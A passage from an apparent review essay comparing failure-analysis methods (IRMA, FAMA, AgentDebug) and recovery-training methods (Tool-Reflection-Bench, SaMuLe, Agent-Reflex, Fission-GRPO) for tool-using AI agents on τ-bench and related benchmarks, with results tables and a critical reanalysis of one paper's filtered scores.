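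IRMA does not check the agent's final tool call, which saves the time a verifier would take. Mishra and colleagues' self-reflection system also brings in the relevant rules before a call takes effect, so the contrast with reflection is narrower than it first appears. The main difference in timing is that the self-reflection agent has already planned its call when it receives the rules.

### Testing IRMA's parts

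Mishra and colleagues tested every combination of the three modules on the 50 airline tasks, using GPT-4o:

| Modules | pass^1 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.416 | 0.16 |
| Constraints | 0.416 | 0.14 |
| Tool suggestion | 0.424 | 0.10 |
| Memory and constraints | 0.428 | 0.22 |
| Memory and tool suggestion | 0.448 | 0.12 |
| Constraints and tool suggestion | 0.380 | 0.16 |
| All three | 0.452 | 0.30 |

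The modules have little effect on the average success rate but a large effect on consistency. The agent solved 15 tasks in all five runs when it had all three modules, compared with 5 when it had only tool suggestions.

Used alone, each module has a lower pass^5 than plain function calling, which reached 0.20 on the same tasks. Giving an agent only some of the information it lacks can therefore make it less reliable.

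The modules also affect one another. Adding tool suggestions to memory alone lowers pass^5 from 0.16 to 0.12, but adding them to memory and constraints raises it from 0.22 to 0.30. Mishra and colleagues conclude that each module addresses a different kind of failure and that an agent needs all three. The results fit this conclusion, since an agent that picks the right tool will still fail if it breaks a rule. But the drop is only two tasks and the rise only four, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

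In a separate test, Mishra and colleagues kept all three of IRMA's modules but replaced the FACT prompt with the standard ReAct prompt, and pass^5 fell from 0.30 to 0.22. About a quarter of IRMA's consistently solved tasks therefore depended on FACT. Much of FACT is advice that would suit almost any agent, such as asking before acting and not making up data, although the researchers arrived at it by examining failures. However, when they combined FACT with function calling, GPT-4o's performance dropped by 12%.

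### How FAMA chooses helpers

IRMA uses the same modules for every model. FAMA, short for Failure-Aware Meta-Agentic framework, first looks at how a particular model fails:

1. The agent attempts every task without helpers, and the program saves each trajectory that scores 0.
2. Four analyst agents read each failed trajectory. Each analyst looks for one category of error, working from a list of possible causes, and writes a verdict with its reasons.
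3. An orchestrator agent reads the four reports along with the trajectory and names the main cause or causes of the failure.
4. A mitigation agent compares these causes with descriptions of the available helpers and recommends a small set of them.
5. The researchers collect the recommendations from all the failed tasks and run the agent again with the chosen helpers.

Steps 2 to 4 can be written as follows, where ξ is a failed trajectory, E the set of error categories and A the full pool of helpers:

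o_e = Analyse_e(ξ), for each category e in E

Ê = Orchestrate({o_e}, ξ)

A* = Mitigate(Ê, A)

Here o_e is one analyst's report, Ê the main cause or causes, and A* the recommended helpers.

The orchestrator is there because an analyst that looks for one kind of error may well find one that did no harm. For example, an agent might enter the wrong order number, correct it after an error message, and then fail for another reason. *Aegis* (2025), an analysis of 142 failed runs, handles this with a fixed rule that counts the first subtask an agent fails to complete and ignores corrected errors that did not affect the outcome. The rule leaves less to judgement than an orchestrator does, though someone still has to assign the failure to a category.

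Saeidi and colleagues used GPT-4o for the diagnosis and then repeated it with GPT-4.1-mini. Both models found the same two leading categories, and the mitigation agent recommended the same helpers both times. This supports the overall pattern, but the two models may still have disagreed about individual runs. In *MAESTRO*'s tests, different judge models sometimes disagreed about the detailed cause of the same failure.

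All the helpers that use a language model ran on Qwen2.5-72B, even when the agent was a 4-billion-parameter model, so some of a small agent's improvement may come from having a model 18 times its size read the policy for it. A company that chose the small model to save money would also have to run the large one.

FAMA also chooses its helpers and measures their effect on the same tasks. The helpers are general-purpose, so they cannot pass on the answers, but the choice may still suit those tasks better than it would suit future customers. *DAAF* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring its method on held-out telecom tasks. The method traces a failure to a part of the system that a developer can edit, then tries out a replacement. On the held-out tasks, it repaired 62.65% of failures and broke 3.23% of the tasks that had been working. FAMA's analysts read only failed runs, so a developer could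 not learn from their reports that a new helper might spoil a run that used to succeed.

### The four categories and their remedies

FAMA's categories build on IRMA's but leave out errors by the simulated customer. For each category, Saeidi and colleagues listed causes for the analysts to look for, 19 in total.

| Category | What goes wrong | One of the listed causes |
|---|---|---|
| Domain policy violation | The agent breaks a company rule | It skips a step that the policy requires |
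| Incorrect retrieval from complex tool outputs | The agent takes the wrong information from a tool result | It miscounts items or gives a wrong total |
| Contextual misinterpretation and hallucination | The agent misunderstands what the customer wants | It confuses which order the customer means |
| Incomplete fulfilment or early stopping | The agent ends before it has done everything | The customer confirms an action, and the agent never carries it out |

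A single run can fit more than one category. Mei Davis's agent broke a rule about exchanges, but it also gave up after the error without trying an alternative, which is listed as a cause of incomplete fulfilment. The boundaries are also somewhat arbitrary. Inventing a value for a tool call is listed as a policy violation, even though a different category has "hallucination" in its name. This could matter because the category influences which helper the mitigation agent recommends.

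The pool contains six helpers. Three are IRMA's modules, with the constraints module now called the domain constraints extractor. The others are a planner, a verifier and a tool output reformulator, which restates tool results. Saeidi and colleagues made the planner and verifier available only on ACEBench, another benchmark of tool use, because its basic agent can call tools but cannot write out its reasoning.

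Saeidi and colleagues tested all four Qwen models on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, and every model had serious trouble with company rules and with understanding the customer. The mitigation agent mostly recommended memory and the constraints extractor, and the final setup used both in seven of the eight cases and memory alone in the other. On τ-trait, which extends τ-bench with customers of varied personalities, unfinished requests became the main problem, and five of the eight setups used only memory. On ACEBench, all four models got the planner and three also got the verifier.

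The remedies therefore varied more between benchmarks than between models. This fits poorly with the argument that each model needs its own set of helpers, although all four models come from one family and others might differ more. A developer building a customer-service agent could reasonably start by adding memory and a short checklist of rules, then read the remaining failures to see what is still missing.

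The memory helper has a setting, K, the number of recent customer messages it keeps. Saeidi and colleagues found that six worked best on retail tasks, where conversations are longer, and two on airline tasks. They conclude that the best K depends on the type of task, not the model. Their final airline setups don't strictly follow this, since two models used two messages, one used four and one used six.

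They also tested whether the recommended helpers were better than other combinations. With Qwen3-14B, they tried three alternatives:

- memory, the constraints extractor and the tool output reformulator
- memory and the tool output reformulator
- memory, the tool output reformulator and tool suggestion

The recommended helpers did best, and Saeidi and colleagues saw the same trend with other models. But all three alternatives include the tool output reformulator. If that helper does harm, almost any set without it might have beaten them, so the test is little evidence of how good the recommendation was. The researchers also report that part of a recommended set sometimes did at least as well as the whole set, so the mitigation agent does not always find the smallest set that works.

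The argument for using fewer helpers is stronger on cost. These are averages for Qwen3-32B on τ-bench, where a token is a word or part of a word:

| Method | Share of tokens from helpers, airline | Seconds, airline | Share of tokens from helpers, retail | Seconds, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0% | 60 | 0% | 49 |
| FAMA | 30% | 91 | 30% | 57 |
| IRMA | about 50% | 150 | 58% | 112 |

On retail tasks, FAMA took only eight seconds longer than ReAct on average, while IRMA took more than twice as long as ReAct. These figures exclude FAMA's diagnosis, which a developer runs once rather than in every conversation.

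### A message to Frank

Saeidi and colleagues illustrate the planner and verifier with an ACEBench task in which a user wants to message Frank to ask whether he is free for lunch the next day. Qwen2.5-72B serves as both the agent and the user.

Without helpers, the agent calls send_message with "user" as the sender and "Frank" as the receiver. The call fails because the Wi-Fi is off. The agent turns it on and tries again, but now the inbox is full. It asks the user which message to delete, deletes the oldest one as told, and tries a third time. The tool then returns an error that the "sender or receiver does not exist". The agent asks the user to confirm the recipient's name. The user confirms that it is Frank and later supplies his phone number and email address. The agent tries these too, and the run fails. Frank's name was correct, but the agent never asked who was sending the message.

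In the second run, a planner writes a list of steps, including logging in to the device and sending the message. A verifier marks each of the agent's actions "PASS" or "RECHECK" and suggests a fix where needed. The agent runs into the same three obstacles. When the tool reports that the sender or receiver does not exist, the agent asks for the correct names of both. The user replies that the sender is Grace, and the message goes through.

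Saeidi and colleagues conclude that these two helpers are enough to solve the task, but the transcript is less convincing. The verifier twice passed a call that named the sender as "User", and the first time it commented that the agent had correctly sent the message. It recommended confirming the names only after the agent had asked for them. The planner's first list did not mention the sender's name either. The run succeeded because the agent worded one question better, and two runs cannot show whether the helpers contributed. IRMA's rule against calling tools with placeholder values might have prevented the mistake on the first call.

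The verifier also has features of both approaches. It reviews the agent's actions one at a time, much as reflection within a run does, and FAMA recommended it for three of the four models on ACEBench after diagnosing their failures. A developer who starts with failure analysis may therefore end up adding a form of reflection.

The example also shows the main limitation that Saeidi and colleagues acknowledge. FAMA can choose only from existing helpers, so it may not fix a failure that none of them covers. For instance, no helper in the pool is meant to find out who the user is. Developers can add helpers without changing the rest of the system, but FAMA cannot identify the need for a new one and design it. The fixed categories could even hide that need, because an analyst limited to a set list of causes may assign a new kind of failure to the closest match, and the mitigation agent will then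 recommend a helper that does not address it.

### AgentDebug: correcting the root cause

FAMA gives the same helpers to all of a model's conversations in one domain, but a diagnosis can also lead to a correction for a single run. *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by where they arise: in the agent's memory, reflection, planning or action, or in the surrounding system. For example, misjudging how much of a task is complete is a reflection error, choosing an impossible action is a planning error, and running out of steps is a system error.

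They labelled failed trajectories from ALFWorld, WebShop and GAIA, a set of questions that test general-purpose assistants. Their debugging framework, *AgentDebug*, looks for the root cause, the error that led to the later ones, and gives the agent feedback about it. In the ALFWorld example from Reflexion, the agent tried in vain to switch on a lamp at desk 2 because it had not noticed the lamp at desk 1, so feedback about the switch would not have helped.

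With this feedback, task success across the three benchmarks rose by up to 26% in relative terms, which would take an agent from 40% to about 50%. In a follow-up, *AgentDebugX*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues had an agent rerun 73 GAIA tasks it had failed, once each, after a diagnosis. It solved 13 of them, compared with 4 to 6 for methods in which the agent corrected itself. Finding the root cause was more useful than general self-correction, although 60 tasks still failed.

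These gains come from a second attempt, as in Reflexion. In customer service, AgentDebug would therefore mainly help developers review past conversations to find what needs fixing.

### Repairs to teams of agents

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) diagnosed failures in systems where several agents work on a task together, and tested repairs based on that diagnosis. Six expert annotators studied seven such systems on more than 200 tasks. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification of the task or the agents' roles, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of the result. The annotators labelled runs independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions until they agreed closely.

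The third group bears directly on self-reflection. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same 14 categories to investigation agents running on newer models. Incorrect verification, in which an agent approves a faulty output, differed more between failed and successful runs than any other failure type. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap is expected, because a run that ends in a wrong answer has usually passed some check. Even so, if a model fails at checking, another check by the same model is unlikely to help much.

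Cemri and colleagues tried two kinds of repair on two of the systems. One of them, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, chief technology officer and programmer. The researchers first rewrote the role prompts so that only the senior agent in a conversation could end it, because junior agents had been ending discussions too early. They then changed the structure so that work continued until the chief technology officer confirmed that the programmers had dealt with every review comment, or until the work reached a maximum number of rounds.

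In the other system, AG2, agents solve maths problems together. One repair gave them a clearer prompt with a section on checking the answer. The other repair divided the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the discussion.

| Version | ChatDev, program-writing tasks | ChatDev, HumanEval | AG2 with GPT-4, maths | AG2 with GPT-4o, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
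| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Better prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| New structure | 40.6% | 91.5% | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The AG2 results support Saeidi and colleagues' view that remedies depend on the model. The new structure added less than a point with GPT-4 but more than four with GPT-4o. Better prompts added about five points with each model and were much simpler to write.

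ChatDev gained most from its new structure, which is partly a targeted fix and partly just more rounds of review and revision. It still failed on about three in five of the program-writing tasks. Cemri and colleagues conclude that such fixes are not enough and that many of the failures call for deeper changes to the systems' design.

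## The case for training recovery into the model

Better prompts and helper agents leave the model unchanged, so it has the same tendencies in every conversation. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, argue that this makes prompted reflection fragile. A model told to "think more" after a failed tool call tends to repeat the mistake. They also criticize the usual methods of training models to use tools, which reward a correct call on the first try and give the model little practice at repairing a bad one. They think developers should treat diagnosis and repair as learnable behaviour.

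### Practising on broken tool calls

Su and colleagues start with conversations in which every tool call is correct, then break one. They use four kinds of corruption, based on failures they collected from real use and from benchmarks:

| Corruption | What the agent does wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | Makes a later call too early | Arranges airport transport before booking the flight or hotel |
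| Redundant call | Repeats a call it has already made | Looks up one bank's services twice and ignores the other three banks |
| Missing call | Skips a call that the task needs | Registers two of a user's four tax documents and stops |
| Wrong arguments | Leaves out or garbles the call's inputs | Checks the water level of some plants without saying where they are |

A language model writes the error message that the tool might have returned. It then compares the correct and broken calls and drafts a short diagnosis. Two annotators spent 18 days editing these drafts. The repair is the original correct call, so it doesn't need to be written. The resulting Tool-Reflection-Bench has about 5,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases.

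In training, the model reads the conversation up to the error message, then must write a reflection, the corrected call and, if the case includes one, a final message to the user. In the transport example, it should explain that the pickup depends on the flight and hotel, then book both before arranging the car.

A program scores each response by multiplying two numbers, S for content and F for format:

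reward = S × F

S = (w_r · s_ref + w_c · s_call + w_f · s_final) / (w_r + w_c + w_f)

The s_ref and s_final terms measure, from 0 to 1, how closely the reflection and final message match the meaning of the reference versions. The s_call term is 1 if every tool name and argument matches the reference, and 0 otherwise. The w terms are weights, and the program drops any part that the reference lacks. F is 1 for a well-formed response and falls if the model omits a required part, adds an unwanted one or makes the wrong number of calls.

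Suppose a case has no final message, and the weights are 0.3 for the reflection and 0.7 for the call. A response with a reflection score of 0.8 and the right call earns 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.94. With the same reflection but one wrong argument in the call, it earns 0.24, so a sensible diagnosis earns little without a working repair. If the reward is close to zero, the program instead gives partial credit for overall similarity to the reference, so the model can learn from its early attempts. The order of the calls within a response does not affect the score, which is odd because one of the four corruptions involves order.

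The model writes four responses to each case, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely. The program skips a case if all four responses score about the same, because none is clearly better than the others.

### Results on BFCL v3 and Tool-Reflection-Bench

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) runs a model's tool calls and checks their effects. The multi-turn part of version 3 has four sets of 200 conversations: ordinary requests, requests where a needed function is missing, requests where a needed parameter is missing, and conversations with a lot of text to read. A conversation counts as correct only if the model passes the checks on every turn. The Tool-Reflection-Bench score is the share of broken calls that the model repairs.

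| Model | BFCL v3 multi-turn, before and after | Repairs in one try, before and after | Repairs within five tries, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1%, 7.1% | 0.7%, 4.7% | 6.8%, 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.0%, 14.9% | 2.4%, 9.3% | 8.0%, 11.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3%, 20.8% | 9.6%, 14.9% | 10.6%, 19.5% |

All three models improved, but even the best still failed about four in five BFCL conversations. Two gained only half a point on requests with a missing function. Su and colleagues suggest that choosing the right tool is harder to learn than correcting its arguments.

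Their comparison with prompting is more direct. When they prompted Llama to diagnose the error before repairing it, its one-try repair rate rose from 0.7% to 1.5%. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the reference responses, brought the rate to 3.2%, and reinforcement learning brought it to 4.7%. The ordering supports their position, but the test uses the same four corruptions as the training data, which favours the trained versions. GPT-4o-mini, without this training, repaired 6.1% in one try, more than the trained Llama.

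### SaMuLe: training the critic

A company may be unable to retrain the model that runs its agent. *SAMULE* (Ge, Romeo and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate critic, called a retrospective model. In most of the experiments, the agent is Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the critic is a Qwen2.5 model with only 3 billion parameters.

To produce examples for the critic, Claude reflects on past runs at three levels:

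- **One run.** Claude compares a failed run with a reference solution, diagnoses the failure and writes a new plan for the next attempt.
- **Several runs of one task.** It looks for common mistakes, adds them to a growing list of error types and labels the steps where they occur.
- **Runs of different tasks with the same error type.** It writes general advice on how to avoid that error.

Claude then merges the three into one reflection for each run. The critic learns to write these reflections from the trajectory alone, because real customer requests come without a reference solution.

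SaMuLe combines reflection with structured failure analysis, but a model draws up the error categories. The list for TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, has 26 error types, such as exceeding the budget or breaking a hotel's minimum-stay rule. Some of them overlap. For example, it is hard to see how a "Travel Time Scheduling Error" differs from a "Travel Time Planning Error".

Ge and colleagues tested SaMuLe on τ-bench with reflection both between and within runs. In the within-run version, the agent predicts the customer's next reply and reflects if the actual reply is very different.

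| Method | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| Reflexion, within a run | 69.8% | 48.5% |
| SaMuLe, within a run | 76.0% | 55.3% |
| Reflexion, three trials | 82.6% | 56.0% |
| SaMuLe, three trials | 87.8% | 66.0% |

SaMuLe beat Reflexion by 5 to 10 points in every comparison. The within-run results are more relevant to a shop, and there its lead on airline tasks is three or four out of 50. Unexpected replies also don't reveal every error. Mei Davis agreed to everything the agent proposed, so nothing she wrote would have prompted it to reflect before it filed the return.

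### Agent-Reflex: training on verified recoveries

In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) train the agent itself, using recoveries that a program has checked. They built 557 simulated services, such as hotel booking, each with a database, tools and 60 tasks. To make the tools fail realistically, they collected 24,510 error messages from agents' runs on nine benchmarks and sorted them into eight families. Unavailable servers account for 34% of these errors, permission problems for 18% and timeouts for 15%. Their program then inserts failures from all eight families into the simulated tools' results.

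Nine models attempt the tasks. An analyser model compares successful and failed runs of the same task and writes recovery advice for each service. For hotel booking, it warns that receiving a payment link means the booking has started, not that anyone has paid.

Qwen3-8B, the model in training, then attempts tasks with this advice available. In some runs it continues from an error, in others it restarts the task, and in a third set a simulated user corrects it partway through, in words based on the advice. The program keeps only the runs that complete the task, and deletes the advice itself before training on them. The model thus learns to act as though it had read the advice. According to *Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains recovery in a similar setting, hints like these help because an untrained model's random runs rarely contain enough successful recoveries to learn from.

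The model then goes through a round of reinforcement learning in which a quarter of the attempts include tool failures. Besides rewarding success, this training reinforces the words and tool calls that would have been more likely if the model's input had included the advice.

Dong and colleagues compared the result with a Reflexion agent built on the same 8-billion-parameter model. They also compared it with EnvScaler and Agent-World, which train models in many simulated services without specifically teaching reflection.

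| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Reflexion | EnvScaler | Agent-World | Agent-Reflex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 11.4 | 6.8 | 15.8 | 14.5 | 17.5 |
| τ²-bench | 26.2 | 34.5 | 37.9 | 54.6 | 62.1 |
| BFCL v4 | 40.4 | 42.7 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 52.9 |
| ACEBench | 54.0 | 64.0 | 72.5 | 72.0 | 78.0 |
| ToolSandbox | 69.1 | 75.4 | 80.5 | 75.6 | 82.5 |

On VitaBench, which covers deliveries, in-store services, travel and some tasks that combine them, Agent-Reflex solved 17.5% of tasks and Reflexion solved 6.8%. This gap exaggerates the benefit of training, because almost half of it comes from Reflexion doing worse than the plain model. Dong and colleagues suggest that when a tool returns something plausible but wrong, a critique from the model that failed tends to restate the failed plan. Reflexion did improve on the plain model on the other four benchmarks.

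EnvScaler is a better comparison. It came within two points of Agent-Reflex on VitaBench, but Agent-Reflex's lead is much larger on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which the customer can also act on the system. Dong and colleagues took most of the figures for other methods from earlier papers, so small differences may reflect how each team ran its tests.

### Reflection or more training?

Training on thousands of extra tool calls might improve a model whether or not it learns to reflect. Su and colleagues do not compare their models with ones trained on the same number of ordinary correct calls, so their BFCL gains could come partly from the extra training.

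SaMuLe's results on TravelPlanner help separate the effect of training a critic from the effect of categorising errors. The agent solved 5.6% of tasks with Reflexion, 9.4% with general advice for each error type but no trained critic, and 20.0% with the full method. With a critic trained by a rival method, which favours reflections that improved the next attempt, it solved 12.8%. Training a critic clearly helped, and so did the quality of the reflections it learned from.

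Dong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with six reinforcement learning methods on the same 2,500 tasks for the same number of steps. Their own method did best, and extra tasks in this stage cannot explain its lead. But only their method had the recovery advice, which a much larger model had written.

*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest test of recovery training. Whenever the model makes a bad tool call in training, the method adds an error message and has the model try several times to recover. The paper compares this with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same number of updates and the same computation per update. After 432 updates, Qwen3-8B scored 46.8% on the multi-turn part of BFCL v4 with recovery practice and 41.8% without it. After 312 updates, the scores were 46.1% and 43.8%. Recovery practice therefore produced gains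 that extra ordinary training did not, though ordinary training accounts for most of the improvement over the model's original 28.8%.

The content of the error message also mattered. In the main experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 42.8%. Recovery practice scored 44.0% with the same generic message after every error and 46.8% with a message specific to the error, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on telling the model what had gone wrong. During training, another model that could see the correct call wrote the specific messages.

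Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach recovery without any reflections to imitate. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) inserted an error into a run and let the original and trained versions of a model continue from the same point. The trained version succeeded 51.3% of the time in a grid game, compared with 38.6% for the original. On coding tasks, it succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9%.

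However, the trained model was no better at choosing its next step in general. Across a mix of ordinary situations, it made the better choice in only 43% of cases in the game and 47% in coding. Its advantage also shrank when it had fewer turns to finish. Zhu and colleagues see a risk for work such as database operations, where an agent may be unable to undo a mistake. Zhang and colleagues' method seems to avoid this problem, since the share of tasks their model completed without any error rose by an average of 1.75 points.

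### What training costs

Training can require little computing. Su and colleagues trained a model in about eight hours on four A100 processors, and Ge and colleagues trained their critic in about an hour on eight. Preparing the data takes more work. Su and colleagues needed correct conversations to corrupt, in addition to the 18 days of editing, and SaMuLe worked best with reference solutions. Agent-Reflex's training set contains 54,000 trajectories, each checked by a program. A shop would have to build a similar dataset for its own tools and rules, or hope that training on other services carries over.

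Training can make an agent worse in other ways. *StateAlign* (2026) reports that some agents trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than the original model on BFCL v4 but invented tools more often. Undoing a side effect like this may require training again, whereas a developer can delete a faulty checklist from a prompt.

### How general is the learned diagnosis?

Su and colleagues' models improved on BFCL, which does not use their four corruptions, so the models learned something that transfers. But Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed collection of errors goes out of date during training, because the model stops making the old mistakes and starts making new ones, so their method uses the errors the model is making at that point.

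Inserted errors are also unusually easy to notice. In Tool-Reflection-Bench, an error message appears immediately after the bad call. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 619 real failures by agents using desktop applications and found that the typical error became visible only 17 steps later. Most of the causes were mistakes in planning or in reading the situation, not faulty actions. When Hu and colleagues trained a model on 8,577 verified recoveries from real failures, the share of errors it noticed in new tasks rose from 19.9% to 35.2%. Training on realistic errors can therefore teach detection as well as repair, although the trained model still missed most errors.

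Agent-Reflex provides the best evidence of transfer to new kinds of error. Its training failures are mostly explicit, such as timeouts and refused permissions. Dong and colleagues tested it on AgentNoiseBench, which also includes tool results that look normal but are misleading or incomplete. Misleading and incomplete results were the two tool problems on which it most clearly beat both the original model and EnvScaler. However, much of its lead under disruption already existed without it. On the τ²-bench tasks, Agent-Reflex lost 26% of its score when disruptions were added, and EnvScaler lost 28%. On VitaBench, the losses were 30% and 41%, which is clearer evidence of robustness.

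None of this training would teach an agent that filing a return blocks an exchange in one particular shop. In the Mei Davis conversation, the first error message appeared when the exchange failed, after the return had gone through. An agent trained to recover might still have done better from there, since it only had to tell her the two amounts the answer key required.

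## What direct comparisons on τ-bench found

Mishra and colleagues compared IRMA, a method built on failure analysis, with reflection on the same tasks, using GPT-4o for both. Saeidi and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for FAMA with each of four Qwen models. Mishra and Saeidi jointly led both projects, so both tests come from one group. The method built on failure analysis beat reflection both times, but the size of its lead varied considerably with the model, the tasks and the measure.

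### IRMA and reflection with GPT-4o

Mishra and colleagues ran each method five times on every task, using GPT-4o for the agent and its helpers. These are the results on all 165 tasks, in percent:

| Method | Airline pass^1 | Airline pass^5 | Retail pass^1 | Retail pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 39.6 | 18.0 | 51.8 | 22.6 |
| Function calling | 42.4 | 20.0 | 60.5 | 26.1 |
| Self-reflection | 44.8 | 20.0 | 51.1 | 18.3 |
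| IRMA | 45.2 | 30.0 | 58.3 | 37.4 |

Compared with ReAct, reflection raised the average success rate on airline tasks by about five points and made almost no difference on retail tasks. It also made the retail agent less consistent, with a pass^5 four points below ReAct's.

IRMA was easily the most consistent method, but its average success rate was less impressive. On airline tasks, it had 113 successful runs out of 250 and reflection had 112. On retail tasks, plain function calling beat it by about two points. (The main results in the paper list IRMA's airline pass^1 as 47.2%. The detailed results have 45.2%, and the leads that Mishra and colleagues quote over other methods fit the lower figure.)

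How can two methods be so close on pass^1 and so far apart on pass^5? At pass^5, a single slip costs as much as five failures. The published scores make it possible to work out how often each agent slipped just once. A task with four successes in five runs adds one-fifth of a task to pass^4 and nothing to pass^5, which gives:

tasks solved exactly four times = 5 × (pass^4 − pass^5) × number of tasks

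For reflection on retail tasks, this is 5 × (0.2383 − 0.1826) × 115, or 32. The same calculation for the other methods gives these counts:

| Method | Airline, all five runs | Airline, exactly four | Retail, all five runs | Retail, exactly four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 9 | 5 | 26 | 18 |
| Function calling | 10 | 8 | 30 | 25 |
| Self-reflection | 10 | 6 | 21 | 32 |
| IRMA | 15 | 2 | 43 | 12 |

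The reflecting agent solved 53 retail tasks at least four times out of five, and IRMA solved 55 that often. On airline tasks, the numbers were 16 and 17. IRMA's advantage on these tasks came mostly from removing occasional failures. A company would value that highly, but IRMA did not make many more tasks solvable than reflection did.

### What the reflecting agent could check

The reflection that Mishra and colleagues tested is not fully general, because it checks for policy violations, one of the error types that the researchers had found by reading failed conversations. The agent pauses before each tool call while one helper retrieves the policy rules that fit the customer's requests and another decides once whether the planned call breaks any of them. An agent given only the instruction "check your work" would be a different system, and probably worse at catching these violations.

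The design also leaves gaps. The check starts only when the agent calls a tool, so it cannot catch information the agent leaves out of a message, such as the $54.04 it never mentioned to Mei Davis. The first helper works from the customer's messages, and the second receives the retrieved rules and the planned call. As described, neither receives the results of earlier tool calls. To apply a rule such as "only delivered orders can be exchanged", a helper also needs to know the order's current status.

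Both systems give the agent relevant policy rules, but IRMA also adds its memory, tool suggestions and FACT prompt. The comparison tests all these differences together, so it cannot isolate the effect of IRMA supplying the rules earlier.

The FACT prompt seems to matter a lot. With the standard ReAct prompt in its place, IRMA's average success rate on airline tasks (pass^1) was 40.0%, compared with 44.8% for the reflecting agent. IRMA solved 22.0% of the tasks in all five runs (pass^5), compared with 20.0% for the reflecting agent, a difference of only one task. A developer could give a reflecting agent the same advice about asking first, but Mishra and colleagues do not report testing that combination.

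They also tried IRMA with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on airline tasks only and without a reflection baseline:

| Method, GPT-4o-mini | pass^1 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 18.8% | 2% |
| Function calling | 23.6% | 2% |
| IRMA | 20.8% | 6% |

The pattern is similar, with function calling ahead on average and IRMA more consistent. Mishra and colleagues conclude that IRMA's benefits carry over to smaller models, but at pass^5 IRMA solves only three tasks and function calling solves one.

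The comparisons with other companies' models are less useful for judging IRMA. IRMA with GPT-4o beat Gemini 1.5 Pro with function calling by 20 points on airline tasks, but GPT-4o with function calling already beat Gemini by 17, so most of the lead came from the model rather than from IRMA.

### The 19-point lead uses filtered tasks

In their abstract, Mishra and colleagues report that IRMA beats self-reflection by 19.1 points in overall pass^5, the average of the airline and retail domains. They calculated this figure after removing tasks with errors in the answer key or in the simulated customer's instructions. On all tasks, IRMA leads by 10.0 points in airline and 19.1 in retail, an average of 14.6. The retail lead matches the figure in the abstract by coincidence.

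Removing faulty tasks is reasonable. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark based on τ-bench, reports that the original still has problems after revisions, including unsolvable tasks and unstable answer keys. But a comparison on filtered tasks is fair only if every method is tested on the same ones.

On retail tasks, the published scores are consistent with 105 remaining tasks for every method. The airline scores are not consistent in this way. Each pass^5 score is a whole number of tasks divided by the size of the set, so the fraction shows how large the set was:

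| Method, filtered tasks | Airline pass^1 | Airline pass^5 | Airline tasks solved every time | Retail pass^1 | Retail pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 52.3% | 29.0% | 9 of 31 | 55.6% | 24.8% |
| Function calling | 60.0% | 32.3% | 10 of 31 | 63.8% | 28.6% |
| Self-reflection | 55.6% | 27.8% | 10 of 36 | 55.6% | 20.0% |
| IRMA | 62.6% | 45.2% | 14 of 31 | 62.5% | 41.0% |

No whole number of tasks out of 31 gives 27.8%, since eight would be 25.8% and nine would be 29.0%. The self-reflection scores at k = 1, 3 and 4 fit a set of 36 tasks, although the score at k = 2 is slightly off. The researchers appear to have scored the reflecting agent on a different set, possibly one that still included some faulty tasks.

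The reflection scores contain another oddity. The researchers removed tasks in two steps, first those with wrong answer keys and then those with faulty instructions. The airline set shrinks from 34 tasks to 31 for the other methods but stays at 36 for reflection, and the number of tasks reflection solves every time rises from 9 to 10. Removing tasks cannot add a solved one, so at least one of these results must be wrong or come from a different run.

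The reflecting agent solved ten airline tasks in all five runs before filtering. If all ten were among the 31 that the other methods kept, its filtered pass^5 would be 32.3%, and IRMA's overall lead would be about 17 points. The lead is large in all of these calculations, but 14.6 points is the safest figure because it includes every task for every method.

When Mishra and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, IRMA's lead over function calling grew, which they take as a sign that IRMA is more robust to errors in the benchmark. The task counts do not support this. No method had solved any of the ten removed retail tasks in all five runs, so IRMA was 13 tasks ahead of function calling both before and after. Its lead in percentage points grew because the total shrank from 115 to 105. On airline tasks, IRMA's lead fell from five tasks to four.

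### Reflection with four Qwen models

Saeidi and colleagues initially compared FAMA with ReAct, function calling and IRMA. They added a self-reflection baseline while responding to peer reviewers, before Saeidi and colleagues published the work in the Findings of ACL 2026, part of a leading conference on computational linguistics. The agents were Qwen3 models with 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters and the older Qwen2.5-72B, which also played the customer in every conversation. These are the average success rates over five runs, or pass^1:

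| Domain and model | ReAct | Function calling | Self-reflection | IRMA | FAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 4B | 32.0 | 27.6 | 33.2 | 30.0 | 37.6 |
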